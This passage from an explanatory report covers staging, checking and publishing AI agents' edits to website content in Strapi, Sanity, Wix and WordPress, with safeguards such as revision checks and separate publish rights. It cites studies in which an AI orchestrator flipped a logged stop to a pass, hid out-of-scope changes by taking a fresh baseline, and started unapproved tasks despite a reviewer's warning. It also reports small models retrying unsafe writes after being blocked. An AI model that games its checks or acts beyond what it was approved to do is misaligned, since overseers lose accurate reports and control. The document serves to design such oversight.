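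Skipping an unready page is harmless if it's the kettle's, because customers see the old description a little longer. But if the policy page has the empty field, Strapi would publish 200 product pages with links to a page that doesn't exist. Partial publication gives up the guarantee that all the pages go live together, which was the reason to group them, so it suits pages that share a publication date but don't depend on each other.

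A bulk publish can also include a bad page. Once someone fills in the kettle's alt text, the page counts as ready, although its description still includes "14-day returns". One click then publishes it with 200 other pages, and the person clicking may have opened only a few. In Strapi, a page can change before publication even after someone has read it carefully, because a release points to each draft instead of keeping a copy. If the agent edits the kettle draft after approval, Strapi publishes the later text.

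Smaller groups reduce both risks, and changes can often be split this way. The 200 product pages depend on the policy page but not on each other, and the policy page doesn't depend on them. The shop can publish the policy page first, while nothing links to it, and then release the product pages 20 at a time. The missing alt text would then delay 19 other pages instead of 200, and a reviewer would have 20 descriptions to read before each click. But the change from 30-day to 60-day returns has to happen on every page at once, so the shop has to check all 201 before any can go live.

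## Automatic checks on a draft before publication

A program can find an empty field on the kettle page by reading only the draft and the CMS's rules. It also needs the shop's returns policy to find out that "14-day returns" is false. Checks can therefore be ordered by how much information they need besides the draft, and those that need more usually cost more to build and run.

| Check | What the program reads | What it tests | If the draft fails | What it misses |
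|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The draft and the site's schema | Required fields have content, prices are numbers, the markup is valid | The CMS refuses to publish and points to the field | A false statement in a correctly filled field |
| References | The draft and the pages and files it points to | Every link and image leads to something | A broken internal link blocks publication; an outside link may only cause a warning, because the other site could be down briefly | A working link to the wrong page |
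| Scope | The draft, its base revision and the task | Nothing changed except what the task named | The job stops until a person allows or discards the extra change | A bad change to something the task did name |
| Rendering | The draft and the site's templates | The page builds and displays properly, including on a phone | The agent gets an error message or a screenshot and tries again | A false page that looks right |
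| Content | The draft and a trusted record | The claims match the record | The sentence goes back for correction, or to a reviewer if the record doesn't cover it | Claims that the record doesn't cover, and errors in the record |

The kettle draft fails the check of form because its photograph has no alt text. But an ordinary required-field rule tests only whether the field contains something, so the agent could pass by entering "image". A minimum length would block that entry, but it would still accept a fluent description of the wrong kettle.

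Only a content check would catch the false returns period, because the phrase contains no link, the task covered the description, and the page displays correctly. The check can be quite simple, because the returns period is a number that the shop keeps in one place. A program can look for any number followed by "-day returns" and compare it with the policy, which would take seconds for all 200 pages. But it would miss "send it back within a fortnight", and somebody has to write a rule like this for every fact worth protecting.

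A content check also has to use the right record. The draft's description and price field both give the old price, so comparing them reveals no conflict. To catch the error, the check would have to read the live price, which is normally left to the drift check.

Sites tend to run the simpler tests first. Kindle Translate, which translates self-published books, checks that it can build a fully formatted book before it evaluates the translation, according to Amazon's *Kindle Translate Quality*. RockCyber's *AI authorship policy* describes a blog where six fixed checks, including one for internal links, can block an AI draft. Two further checks use AI models to assess factual grounding and claims about named third parties.

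### Dry runs

A dry run computes a change without saving it. For example, the file-copying program rsync can list everything it would copy or delete without doing either. A dry run of the kettle job would list 200 descriptions to change and one image to delete. Since the owner didn't ask for any deletions, the image should stand out before it is deleted.

Dry runs are less reliable with AI than with ordinary software. If the data hasn't changed, rsync will normally make exactly the changes its dry run listed. A language model may write something different each time, so if the owner approves the descriptions from a dry run and the agent then generates them again, customers may get text that nobody approved. To avoid this, the system has to save the text from the dry run as a draft and publish that.

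A dry run can also miss anything that happens only when the edit is saved, such as a permission error or an automatic email to subscribers.

### Comparing changed files with declared files

A scope check needs a list of what the agent may change. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a workflow for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that makes such a list for every task. They used it on nine pieces of work in seven projects. Five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a research paper, so the results aren't only about software.

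1. The user approves a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. Each task names the files it may change.
2. The main agent, called the orchestrator, records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder.
3. The orchestrator gives each task to a separate agent, the executor, which receives only that task and a fixed instruction to stay within its files.
4. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator takes a new inventory and compares it with the original. Any change to a file that no completed task declared is supposed to stop the work.

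The logs contain 247 of these comparisons, and the orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11. A program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage caused six of the 11. In three, the orchestrator had changed files outside any task, mostly because users asked it to. A verification command that rebuilt some files caused another. The executor caused only one, when it ran a syntax check on its own initiative and left temporary files behind.

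The check stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases, because the orchestrator both ran the check and decided what to do about the result. It once logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the orchestrator continued anyway. At least three other times, it took a new inventory that already included changes made outside the tasks, so later comparisons treated them as normal. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean, so 11 is an undercount.

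The design can miss changes even when the agent follows it. It covers only the project folder, so a similar check on the shop's product pages would miss an image deleted from the media library. The comparison is also cumulative. If an early task lets the agent change the kettle's price and a later one lets it only shorten the description, the check would miss a second price change during the later task, because the page is already on the list.

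No comparison group worked without the list or the check, so the executor's good record can't be credited to either. An experiment by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom cite, gives better evidence for the list. In 76 paired scenarios, a coding agent never acted outside the request when its prompt ended with a statement of what was and wasn't authorised. Without that statement, it acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs.

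Abdo and Brom suggest letting ordinary software run the check and impose a stop that the model can't override, though they haven't tested this. The software could compare hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to ignore files whose dates have changed but whose contents haven't. A CMS that stores revisions could also compare individual fields. For the kettle job, the rule would be that only the description may differ from revision 17. That would catch a changed price or removed alt text, but not the returns period.

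### Agentic Transaction

Checks can also run while the agent is still working, so that later steps don't build on a bad one. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent built on this principle, using the all-or-nothing rule of database transactions.

In each cycle, the agent explores the data with read-only code, then writes and runs the code for the next step of the analysis, and validates the result. The system adds the result to the shared workspace and the agent's memory only if validation succeeds. Otherwise, it tries again, up to twice.

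Validation looks for ordinary error messages and asks a language model to criticise the work. It also tests whether the code depends on what the agent found in the data. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. Sun and colleagues define confidence in a piece of text as

confidence = exp(average of the log-probabilities of its tokens).

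Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for instance, give a confidence of 0.6. The system calculates this confidence twice for the important parts of the code, once with the notes from exploration and once without them. If the notes make little difference, the code probably rests on general expectations rather than on this data set. The system tries again if even the largest difference is below 0.50. A similar test covers decisions such as which rows to include.

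A version of this for prose might catch the kettle error without a special rule about returns, since reading the shop's policy wouldn't make "14-day returns" any more likely. It would probably also flag many true statements, such as that a kettle boils water, because a model can be fully confident of them before it reads anything about the product.

Sun and colleagues tested the agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks that draw on 1,700 files. It scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code running on the same Qwen model. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the gap shrank to 3.2 points (77.4% against 74.2%), while the cost rose from $0.12 to $0.61.

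When they also let failed attempts update the workspace and memory in one of the benchmark's six subject areas, the score there fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. This supports keeping failed work out of later steps, but the test covered only one area, and the agent's scores on individual tasks varied considerably between runs. The benchmark measures whether an analysis reaches the right answer, not how many errors a publisher would keep from readers.

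### Wikipedia's limits on unedited machine translation

Wikipedia's Content Translation tool can place a machine translation beside the original article for a person to edit and publish. The tool measures how much of the machine's text the person has left unchanged, because a very high share suggests that nobody has reviewed the translation. It cannot check whether the translation is accurate.

The tool disables the "Publish" button if the share of unedited machine translation is above a limit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *CX2*, the developers' 2018 record of the feature, gives a default limit of 99%, which blocks only text that is almost untouched. The tool also warns about individual paragraphs that retain more than 85% of the machine translation.

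Each language's Wikipedia can set its own limit. The latest settings in Wikimedia Phabricator's *MT thresholds hardcoded in section translation* are from spring 2025, when some Wikipedias had limits as low as 45%. Assamese Wikipedia blocked publication above 80% and showed warnings from 70%. Until spring 2025, the mobile editor ignored these settings and used 95% for every Wikipedia.

The tool also takes account of problem paragraphs and of whether editors have recently deleted the translator's other work. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Simplify the system of limits to make it more predictable*, a proposal that was still open in May 2024, would combine these factors into one limit:

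limit = i − D × i/3 − H × i/6 + H × (r/p) × i/12

Here i is the Wikipedia's ordinary limit. D is 1 if editors deleted one of the translator's articles in the past month, and H is 1 if the translation has at least two problem paragraphs; otherwise each is 0. p is the number of problem paragraphs, and r is the number of those that the translator has marked as reviewed. In Wikimedia Phabricator's example, Indonesian Wikipedia has an ordinary limit of 70%. A translator with a recent deletion and five problem paragraphs, all marked as reviewed, would get a limit of 40.8%. Marking problem paragraphs as reviewed removes only half the penalty for them, which is sensible because a click is weak evidence that the translator read the paragraph.

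People can easily satisfy the measure without reviewing anything. During testing in 2018, a team member noted that the error disappeared after minimal editing. The measure can also block careful reviewers. For example, software translates very well between Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, so a reviewer may find almost nothing to change. The developers also list reordered words and languages without spaces as problems for the calculation.

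Editors delete articles made with the tool less often than other articles. *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles* (Velaga, 2024) gives rates of about 3% for the tool's articles and 12% for others. In April to June 2024, the most recent quarter in Wikimedia's *Deletion statistics comparison*, the rates were 4.73% and 11.46%. On 16 Wikipedias, editors deleted the tool's articles more often than others. On Uzbek Wikipedia, they deleted 13.3% of the tool's articles and 2.8% of others.

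These figures don't show that the limits work. An article that already exists in one language is more likely to be on a subject Wikipedia accepts, and a small Wikipedia may have few people looking for bad articles. Velaga's analysis of about 500,000 translations casts doubt on the measure. Among articles by translators who had edited before, those that survived contained 72% machine translation on average, while those that were deleted contained 61%. More human editing might just mean that the text was difficult. The data also leaves out translations that the tool blocked, so the limits could still be stopping the worst ones.

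Velaga found a much stronger association with a basic quality standard. An article meets it by passing at least five of six tests, such as having four references, two links to other Wikipedia articles and an image. Editors deleted almost none of the translations that met it. Velaga therefore suggests adding similar checks, such as blocking a translation with no links or references. These checks would be harder to pass by changing a few words, but a translation could still pass with a reference that doesn't support the sentence before it.

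The share of text a translator edits reveals little about accuracy, because a translator could rewrite a third of an article for style and still leave a wrong date in it. OKA, an organisation that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI, reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that translators changed 27% of the AI's text across 119 articles, but only 5 to 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original. If Wikipedia's tool counted changes in the same way, a typical article, with 73% of its text unchanged, would easily pass the default limit but fail a limit of 70%.

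English Wikipedia's guideline on LLM translation requires a reviewer skilled in both languages. According to 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles*, OKA translators who receive four warnings in six months for text that fails verification can be blocked if editors find another case.

### Using a second AI model as a checker

A second AI model could detect that "send it back within a fortnight" conflicts with a 30-day policy, which a text search would miss. It is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the agent puts a false claim on each of 10 of the 200 pages. A checker that misses one false claim in five at random would miss about two of them, but it might miss all ten if they came from an assumption that both models share.

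The kettle's returns period could easily be such an assumption. UK law gives online shoppers 14 days to cancel most orders, so "14-day returns" is common on shop websites and a second model would be unlikely to flag it. With the shop's policy in its prompt, the checker only has to compare two numbers. For errors like this, giving the checker the right evidence probably matters more than choosing a different model.

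The evidence on whether language models make the same errors is indirect. A study in the proceedings of the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026)* compared English-to-Dutch translations by four language models and found their output more homogeneous than human translation. Models that write alike don't necessarily make the same factual mistakes, but the result is a reason not to treat their checks of a draft as independent.

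Reviewing a draft in a new session with the same model may help somewhat. In an experiment by Song, which Abdo and Brom summarise, a review in a new session found more planted errors than a second review in the session that had produced the text. But it did not do significantly better than a single review in that session, or than a review by a separate reviewer given the context.

Abdo and Brom's own workflow includes an AI reviewer that checks each planning document against a fixed list of defects. On first review, it found at least one problem serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents. Only five of its 111 reports were clean, although its instructions describe a clean report as the usual result. Nobody established which of the problems were real, so the reviewer may have been very useful or far too strict.

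The reviewer was also supposed to work without seeing the orchestrator's commentary. But 39 of the 81 recorded prompts included extra text from the orchestrator, such as claims that it had fixed earlier problems. Using ordinary software to build the prompt could prevent this. For the kettle page, that prompt would contain the draft, the live price and the returns policy, but not the agent's account of its work.

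A correct warning does little if the agent can ignore it. In one project, the reviewer reported that nobody had approved a set of new tasks to replace a book chapter's figures. The orchestrator edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking anyone. The users objected after the figures had changed and ordered the orchestrator to restore the originals. On a website, the CMS can enforce the warning by keeping "Publish" disabled until a person has dealt with it.

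## Checking whether the live version changed while the draft waited

The kettle draft still has the £40 price from revision 17, while the live page, now at revision 18, lists £45. If someone approves the draft and the CMS replaces the whole live page with it, revision 19 will have the new description and the old price.

Programmers call this a lost update, which happens when an older copy overwrites somebody's newer change. The agent never edited the price field, but the older copy included it. The CMS reports success and doesn't alert the colleague, so the shop undercharges by £5 until somebody notices.

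In Sanity's support thread *Draft Publishing Overwrites Backend Token Updates* (2020), a customer traced missing data to the publishing of old drafts. An editor would open a document, perhaps by accident, and leave an unpublished draft. The customer's server would then update the published document, sometimes days later. When another editor found the draft and published it, the server's changes were lost. Sanity's staff confirmed the explanation and called the behavior a limitation of the draft model.

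The customer tried to spot old drafts by their dates, but this didn't work. A draft's creation date was that of the original document, and its modification date advanced with every edit, so typing one character in a week-old draft made it look newer than the live page. For the time being, the customer decided to ask editors to discard any draft they hadn't worked on in the last minute or so. A recorded base revision is more reliable than either date because it still identifies the version the draft came from after later edits.

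### Publishing only if the revision still matches

The basic protection is to publish a draft only if the live page is still at the draft's base revision. The kettle page is at revision 18 and the draft's base is revision 17, so the CMS does not publish the draft and the price stays at £45.

The comparison and the write have to be one indivisible step. If a program reads the live revision, finds 17, and publishes half a second later, it will overwrite any new price the colleague saves in that half-second. The CMS can prevent this by making other writes to the page wait until it has compared and published. *REVISE* (2026) describes a system for agents whose inputs can change while they work. The system uses a single lock to keep inputs from changing while it checks and saves an agent's result, and any outside actions by the agent stay staged until the check succeeds.

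Sanity now offers such a check as an option in its publishing requests. For the kettle page, it works as follows.

1. When the program makes the draft, it stores the published document's revision. (Sanity's revision identifiers are strings of characters, but 17 will do here.)
2. When someone approves the draft, the program sends a request to publish it, with the field ifPublishedRevisionId set to 17.
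3. Sanity compares this with the current revision. If they match, it publishes the draft in the same transaction.
4. If they don't match, Sanity returns the error "409 Conflict" and leaves the live page alone.

A similar field makes publication fail if the draft itself has changed, and another makes copying a page into a release fail if the page has changed since the program read it.

All these conditions are optional, and a request without them publishes the old price. For the check to work, the program also has to send the revision that the draft was copied from. If it instead looks up the live revision just before publishing, it sends 18, Sanity finds a match, and the £40 draft goes live.

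That number has recently become easier for agents to get. In August, Sanity (2026) announced that its agent tool for editing documents reports which published revision each draft it creates came from. Sanity's tools for changing a site's schema require the agent to supply the current version, but Sanity describes its agent tool for publishing as taking only document identifiers. The publishing tool may compare revisions internally, though the description doesn't mention it. A developer who wants the check can have ordinary software send the publishing request instead of the agent.

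The check is also awkward for groups of pages. If the program puts 200 publishing commands in one request, each with its own condition, one outdated page cancels all 200. For a content release, Sanity lists a condition on the revision of the release itself, which detects changes to the release's title or date, but lists none on the live pages that the release will replace.

Wix's publishing call, *PublishDataItemDraft*, has no equivalent. It lists two inputs, the collection and the item, and neither identifies which version of the live item the draft came from. Publishing the kettle draft therefore puts the price back to £40 without a warning.

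An agent could do its own check by recording the Wix item's last-modified date when it makes the draft and reading that date again just before publishing. Someone could still edit the item in the short gap between the check and the write, but this is much better than no check over a two-day wait. Wix's *CMS Draft & Publish Workflow* tells agents to read the item again after publishing, because the changes to the two collections may not happen together. This confirms that the draft went live, but only after it has overwritten the colleague's price.

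Refusing to publish a conflicting edit protects the edit that was published first but makes more work for the second person. In Sitecore's search product, two people can edit the same source, which defines some of the content to be searched. According to Sitecore's *Resolve conflicts due to multiple users*, the first to publish succeeds, while the second gets an error and has to go back to the live version and redo the edit. Sitecore recommends saving a copy of any complicated work elsewhere before going back. An agent can easily redo 200 descriptions, but somebody has to read them again.

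### Merging field by field

The colleague changed the price and the agent changed the description, so it seems both edits can be kept. A three-way merge tries to keep both by comparing each field in three versions: the base (B), the live page (L) and the draft (D).

- If D = B, the draft didn't change the field, so keep L.
- If L = B, only the draft changed it, so take D.
- If L = D, both sides made the same change, so take either.
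- Otherwise, both sides changed it differently, so report a conflict.

To check whether the live page has changed, a program needs the base, which is the version the draft was made from. With only the live page and the draft, it can detect that one price is £45 and the other £40, but not which is newer.

| Field | Base, revision 17 | Live, revision 18 | Agent's draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
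| Price | £40 | £45 | £40 | Keep £45 |
| Description | The old, long text | The old, long text | "A £40 kettle with 14-day returns" | Take the new text |
| Photograph | kettle.jpg | kettle.jpg | kettle.jpg | Keep kettle.jpg |

The merge finishes without a conflict, but on the resulting page "a £40 kettle" costs £45. Each edit agreed with the rest of the page when its author made it, but the merge rule treats the fields as independent, and the description repeats the price. A clean merge means only that the two sides didn't change the same field in different ways.

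The merge does make this error easier to find, because the price field and the description agreed in the draft but disagree on the merged page. It makes sense to rerun the automatic checks on the merged page and to show reviewers that page instead of the original draft. Better still, the description could leave out the price, since the page already displays it.

Products handle real conflicts differently. According to Craft CMS's *Drafts & Revisions*, the CMS tracks which fields someone has edited in a draft. When a person opens the draft in the control panel, the CMS merges in changes from the live page, leaves the edited fields unchanged, and displays a notice of the merge. If the agent has edited the kettle's description in the draft and a colleague has meanwhile corrected a safety warning in the live version, the draft keeps the agent's text without the correction. A hurried reviewer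 could easily take the notice to mean that the draft is up to date.

Whether two edits conflict also depends on the unit of comparison. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a version-control layer for databases, compares whole rows. If the kettle is one row in a product table, the price and description edits conflict because both sides changed that row. The user chooses in advance how to handle such conflicts. FAIL stops the merge, SKIP keeps the live row and loses the new description, and ACCEPT takes the agent's row and restores the old £40 price. Comparing rows is less precise than comparing fields, but with FAIL it would stop the bad kettle page, which a field comparison lets through.

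Experience in programming suggests that conflicts are common when agents work in parallel. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found conflicts in 27.67% of simulated merges of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) by AI coding agents. Xu and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 40.2% of repositories had agents' pull requests open at the same time. Pairs from different agents were rare, but they conflicted 41.7% of the time, significantly more often than pairs from the same agent.

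A website whose pages are mostly separate would probably have fewer conflicts than a code project. But both studies counted conflicts that version-control software can detect, and that software would report the kettle merge as successful. Nearly 42% of the conflicts that Xu and Karthik found were structural, such as one side deleting a file that the other had changed. Similarly, a colleague might delete the kettle page from the shop's site because the kettle is discontinued, and publishing the draft could then put it back on sale.

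### Checking the facts that matter

A revision check has the opposite weakness to a clean merge, because it blocks the draft after any change to the page, however minor. If the colleague had only corrected a spelling mistake, the revision would still have gone from 17 to 18. On a site that stores stock levels with the product page, every sale could block the draft.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that invalidate a pending action from changes that don't. In its example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. While the refund awaits approval, the limit may fall to £90, which still permits it, or to £50, which doesn't. Both changes create a new version of the record, but only the second removes the justification for the refund. The paper's system records the conditions that justify an action, checks them again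 just before acting, and then chooses one of four responses.

| Change while the refund waits | Response |
|---|---|
| The limit falls to £90 | Go ahead |
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and go ahead |
| Someone corrects the record to show that the product wasn't defective | Reconsider the refund |
| The limit falls to £50, or somebody else issues the refund | Block it |

In 210,000 test runs, stopping on every new version prevented all the invalid actions but also forced the agent to replan in all 84,000 safe runs. The selective system made no errors. However, the runs repeated just 15 cases, and the team had written the conditions for each. The perfect score therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but not that anyone can list the right conditions for a real task.

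For the kettle, the conditions might be that the price is £40 and the returns period is 14 days. The second would fail as soon as it was checked against the shop's policy. But someone has to extract those conditions from a sentence, and if an agent leaves one out, it won't be checked. Lyu and colleagues suggest linking a decision to everything the agent read if the real dependencies are uncertain. For an agent that copied the whole page, that is nearly the same as a revision check.

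### What "Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe" measured

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares these checks on a real PostgreSQL database. The tests cover 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or giving somebody access. Each operation comes with harmful and harmless changes that happen before the agent's write.

In one example, an agent is about to put a data snapshot into use because the snapshot has passed validation. Before the agent's write arrives, the snapshot might fail a new validation, which is harmful, or only an audit number might change, which is harmless. Both changes give the snapshot a new version number. Another harmless change adds a note elsewhere and doesn't change the snapshot's version number.

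The team ran 3,520 scripted trials of each method. Another program made a harmful change at the worst possible moment in 1,600 of them and a harmless change in another 1,600. Nothing changed in the remaining 320. All percentages in the table are shares of the 3,520 trials.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Safe actions blocked | Valid final result | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
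| Check, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Block if anything in the database changed | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Block if the record's version changed | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Test the relevant facts while writing | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Use a full database transaction and retry after a conflict | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
| Lock the record, test the facts, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |
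| Check permission in another system, then write | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.32 ms |

The version check stopped every harmful change, but it also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. Testing the facts stopped the same harmful changes without blocking any safe actions. Some methods score above 54.5% because a final result could be valid even if the other program had produced it. Locking scored highest because it made the other program wait. That works for a write lasting a fraction of a second, but a shop can't lock its prices for two days while a reviewer is away.

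Checking in a separate step did no better than not checking, because the test always made the change between the check and the write. With more natural timing, at most 0.2% of attempts with a separate check resulted in unsafe writes. The gap matters less when it is very short, but checking a draft at approval and publishing it at midnight would leave a gap of hours.

The version check blocks more safe actions as the share of harmless changes rises. With 16 other programs making frequent changes, it blocked safe actions in 4.8% of attempts when 10% of those changes were harmless, and in 45.5% when 70% were. All the median times are under a millisecond, so on a website almost all of the burden would come from blocked work, since each wrongly blocked page needs another draft and another review.

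#### Who keeps the version number

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a language model can be trusted to supply the version number. They ran 3,456 proposals from three small models through the database. Unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of cases when the check used the number in the model's proposal, and in none when it used the number the software had saved while showing the model the record.

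The difference came from models that wrote the wrong version number. If a model had seen version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change then moved the record to 18, the check passed. Phi-4-mini made this kind of mistake in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its writes were unsafe. Models that copied the number accurately had unsafe-write rates of 1.1% or less. Stronger models may rarely get the number wrong, but the software already has it, so there is little reason to have a model copy it.

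#### Facts left off the list

A test of the relevant facts catches changes only to the facts that someone has included. When the team removed the condition about permission, the test missed every change that withdrew permission. They also tried five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval. The facts test missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the record itself but missed the two that changed something elsewhere.

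The shop has the same problem with its returns policy, which is a separate record. If the shop extends its returns period while the drafts wait, the kettle page's description becomes wrong, but the page is still at revision 17 and passes the revision check. The check can miss a harmful change to another record even though it can block a harmless edit to the page itself.

Even adding the missing condition may not be enough. One hazard was deleting a file just as another program began to refer to it. Checking for references worked if the reference already existed when the deletion began. But when the two operations overlapped, the check allowed the unsafe deletion in all 100 trials, because the database was checking a slightly older view of the data. Making both programs lock the same record first stopped every unsafe deletion and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. Even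 a careful agent can't fix this alone, because the program that adds references must also take the lock.

#### What agents do after a refusal

After blocking unsafe actions, the team tested how often the model proposed the same kind of unsafe write again.

| What the model received | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| A notice that the version had changed, with data from a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
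| The same notice, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A notice that a required condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

The models were small, and their results varied widely. With the current data and a notice about the version, Llama-3.2-3B still retried in 86.7% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 1.2%. A more capable agent would probably do better, but the result suggests that publishing tools could easily improve their error messages by including what changed. If an agent receives only "409 Conflict", it knows that a revision has changed, and the easiest response is to fetch the new revision number and send the old draft again. With a message such as "The price was £40 when you copied this page and is now £45", the agent can find the sentence that needs rewriting.

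Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so their percentages don't predict how often a website would have trouble. Their operations also depend on clear-cut fields, such as whether a validation passed, and few facts in a product description are that easy to test.

The writes in these tests changed only the necessary fields, so a harmless edit by someone else survived. Many CMSs replace the whole page instead. On those systems, a draft could correctly pass the facts test because a spelling correction doesn't affect the agent's description, but publishing the draft would then erase the correction. The facts test needs a merge as well on such systems.

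### How waiting time increases drift

A long wait gives other people more time to edit the live page. Suppose edits to each page arrive independently at an average rate of λ per day, and a draft waits for t days. The chance that at least one edit arrives during the wait is

P = 1 − e^(−λt).

If λ is 0.05, each page gets an edit about once every 20 days. If the drafts wait two days, λt is 0.1 and P is about 9.5%, so about 19 of the shop's 200 pages will have changed before their drafts go live. If the drafts wait one hour, the expected number is about 0.4.

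| Wait | Chance that a given page changes | Expected number of changed pages out of 200 | Chance that at least one of the 200 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 0.4 | 34% |
| 1 day | 4.9% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 days | 9.5% | 19 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 week | 29.5% | 59 | Over 99.9% |

Without any check, publishing whole drafts after two days would erase someone's edits on about 19 pages. With a revision check on each page, those 19 would need another review and the other 181 could go live. If one edit in five affected a fact in the description, only about four pages would need new text, and the rest could be merged and published, given a perfect test of the facts.

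The last column matters if the shop publishes all 200 pages at once. After two days, a request with a revision condition for every page will almost certainly fail because at least one page will have changed. Publishing in groups of 20 would help only a little, since about 86% of the groups would still contain a changed page. After a wait of only an hour, about 4% would.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the risk from Wix's unavoidable gap between checking and publishing. If the agent checks each page one second before publishing it, about one in every 8,600 jobs of 200 pages would lose an update. Checking late provides most of the benefit, even when the system can't check and publish in a single step.

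But edits to real pages aren't independent. A supplier's price rise might change 60 kitchen products in one afternoon, and then nothing might change for a month. The long-run average could be the same, but most jobs would have no drift and a few would have a lot. A shop that knows when its prices update can start the agent afterwards. It can also make fresh drafts shortly before the reviewer is free, instead of letting Friday's drafts wait until Monday.

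### Staging copies that fall out of date

Drift can also affect where a draft is tested. A shop may keep a staging copy of its whole site, with the products, policies and settings from the day it made the copy. Tests on that copy show whether a draft would have worked on the site as it was that day.

Suppose the shop copied its site on 1 November, when its returns period was 30 days, and extended the period to 60 days on 10 November. On 15 November, someone corrects the kettle's description to "30-day returns", and the content check on the staging copy passes it. The description will be wrong as soon as it goes live, but the kettle's live price and revision may not have changed, so a revision check on its page wouldn't detect the error.

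Settings such as permissions can also become outdated. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of their facts check that read permissions from an old copy. It allowed every action whose permission had been withdrawn since the copy was made, just as it would have if it hadn't checked permissions at all.

Some systems block a write when they detect this kind of mismatch. In *Documenting Data API v2 errors*, a forum thread from the website builder Webflow, a user described making a field required without publishing the change. When the user tried to update a live item, Webflow returned a 409 error with the message "The collection structure changed since the last publish". Significa's *Drafts and publishing* describes a similar check in its CMS, which blocks users from restoring an old version of a page if the stored data no longer fits the current schema, for example because a field has changed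 from text to a number.

When an agent writes a draft, Sanity checks it against the deployed schema, and it applies stricter rules when the agent publishes. But its agent tools skip custom validation rules and list the skipped rules in the response. A shop that relies on a custom rule to compare returns periods would need to run it separately before publication.

Fresh copies reduce the problem, and making them can take little time and storage. Gou and colleagues cloned a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds, using about 314 KB of extra storage, because the clone initially shares its data with the original. A full copy took 114.6 seconds and 34 GB. With cloning this fast, a shop could make a new staging copy for every test instead of maintaining one for months.

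A database clone leaves out anything stored elsewhere, such as page templates or the settings of a payment service. The shop can record which version of these each test used and repeat the test if the live version has changed by publication day.

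## Who may publish, and what human reviewers catch

An agent that can both write and publish drafts can publish one a second after writing it, with much the same result for the shop as a live edit. A draft is a firm barrier only if the agent's credentials (the key or login it uses to reach the CMS) don't allow publishing.

### Separating the right to write from the right to publish

In Wix, one permission, "Write Data Items", covers creating, editing and publishing a draft. An agent that has this permission for the 200 descriptions can normally publish them too. A collection can restrict individual actions for particular callers, so the shop may be able to stop the agent from publishing. But a program can't look up these restrictions in advance, and Wix tells agents to try the action and handle a refusal. An owner who wants to be sure the agent is blocked has to let it try to publish something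 harmless.

WordPress separates the two rights through roles. An account with the Contributor role can write posts and submit them for review but can't publish them. An agent with this role could draft an article about kettles, but an editor would have to publish it. The role is less useful for existing pages because a Contributor can't edit published content. To shorten the 200 descriptions, the agent would need a stronger role, which would normally include the right to publish.

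GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, has stricter rules for its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. The agent proposes changes in a draft pull request, which is kept separate from the main code. It can add changes to only one branch, and it can't mark its draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it, so a person has to review and merge it. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work doesn't count, and somebody else has to approve it. Likewise, a person who schedules an agent to run can't approve its results.

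Requiring someone other than the requester to approve the agent's edits prevents one person from getting any change through alone. It also brings in someone with different knowledge, such as a colleague who knows the returns policy. A one-person shop can't do this, but the nearest substitute may be to read the drafts the next morning.

These limits fail if the agent uses a person's login, because it then has all of that person's rights. A separate account also makes it clear in the history which changes the agent made. GitHub records Copilot as the author of its changes and the person who requested them as co-author.

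The approver doesn't have to be human. Since September, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code review, which is separate from the coding agent, give approvals that count toward a project's requirement. This is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Claude Ship, a set of agents that Anthropic launched in November, can approve changes under a policy that the team writes in plain language, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). If the team also turns on automatic merging, a change can reach the main code without any human involvement. The policy is a file stored alongside the code, so it would be wise to have a person review any change to it.

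### Site Agent and the "destructive" label

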